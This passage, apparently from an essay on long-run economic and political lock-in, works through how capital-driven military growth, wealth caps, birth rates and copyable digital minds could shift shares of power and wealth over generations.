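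Military power can shift between countries much faster than wealth shifts between patient and impatient owners. Trammell and Patel warn that the country which attracts the most capital could soon outgrow the rest of the world combined. Suppose it starts with 10 percent of world output and grows 30 percent a year while the other countries grow 5 percent. It would overtake all of them together after about ten years. Over the same period, patient owners whose wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than other people's would go from holding 10 percent of the world's wealth to about 12 percent. The owners who invested in that country would have given its government military superiority, and that government might not share their values.

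The people who win a contest for force are also likely to have different traits from those who win a contest for wealth. MacAskill thinks a global dictator would be more likely than most people to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictator also never has to face open criticism, which MacAskill considers important for moral progress. Yet wealth can help decide who gets power. Mowshowitz quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires did not turn their money into political power but has had to stop saying it.

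Dominance in wealth would therefore probably not lock in anybody's values by itself. It could do so under a government that was very hard to replace and committed to protecting property whatever the owners wanted to do with it. The people who designed that government would then have made the decisive choice, and market selection would determine the details. MacAskill expects such developments to come early. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the long-run future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

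### When birth rates decide

A lasting government could also choose to limit wealth. Trammell and Patel consider a permanent cap on the ratio of the highest income to the median. Patience would bring no further advantage to anyone who had reached the cap, and the amount of wealth serving a set of values would depend on how many people held them.

A tight cap on fortunes reverses the effect of having children. Without a cap, a large family divides its fortune into smaller parts, and as long as people live on wages, parents with many children also have less to spend on educating each one. Under a tight cap, having many heirs is much less of a disadvantage, because no fortune can grow far larger than the typical one.

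Suppose patient families make up a tenth of the population and each hold ten times as much wealth as any other family, the most the cap allows. Together they own 53 percent of all wealth. If they have two children per couple and everybody else has four, the number of patient families stays the same while the rest of the population doubles every 30 years. The patient families' share falls to 36 percent after one generation and below 1 percent after seven.

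The same arithmetic applies among the capped majority. If a religious community starts as 1 percent of the population and has four children per couple while everyone else has two, it makes up half the population after about 200 years. It grows 2.3 percentage points a year faster than everyone else, slightly more than the gap between the patient and impatient owners. This advantage lasts only if the children keep their parents' faith and go on having large families. The community would not need to save anything, and if people still voted, it could eventually abolish the cap.

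The cap would also need a rule about who counts as a person. Mowshowitz questions why every human mind should have a right to roughly equal wealth when more capable AI minds have no such right. If AI systems or digital copies of people did have that right, copying would replace birth as the way to gain a larger share of wealth. A mind that started as one millionth of the population and doubled its number of copies every year would make up half of the population after about 20 years if the number of other minds stayed constant.
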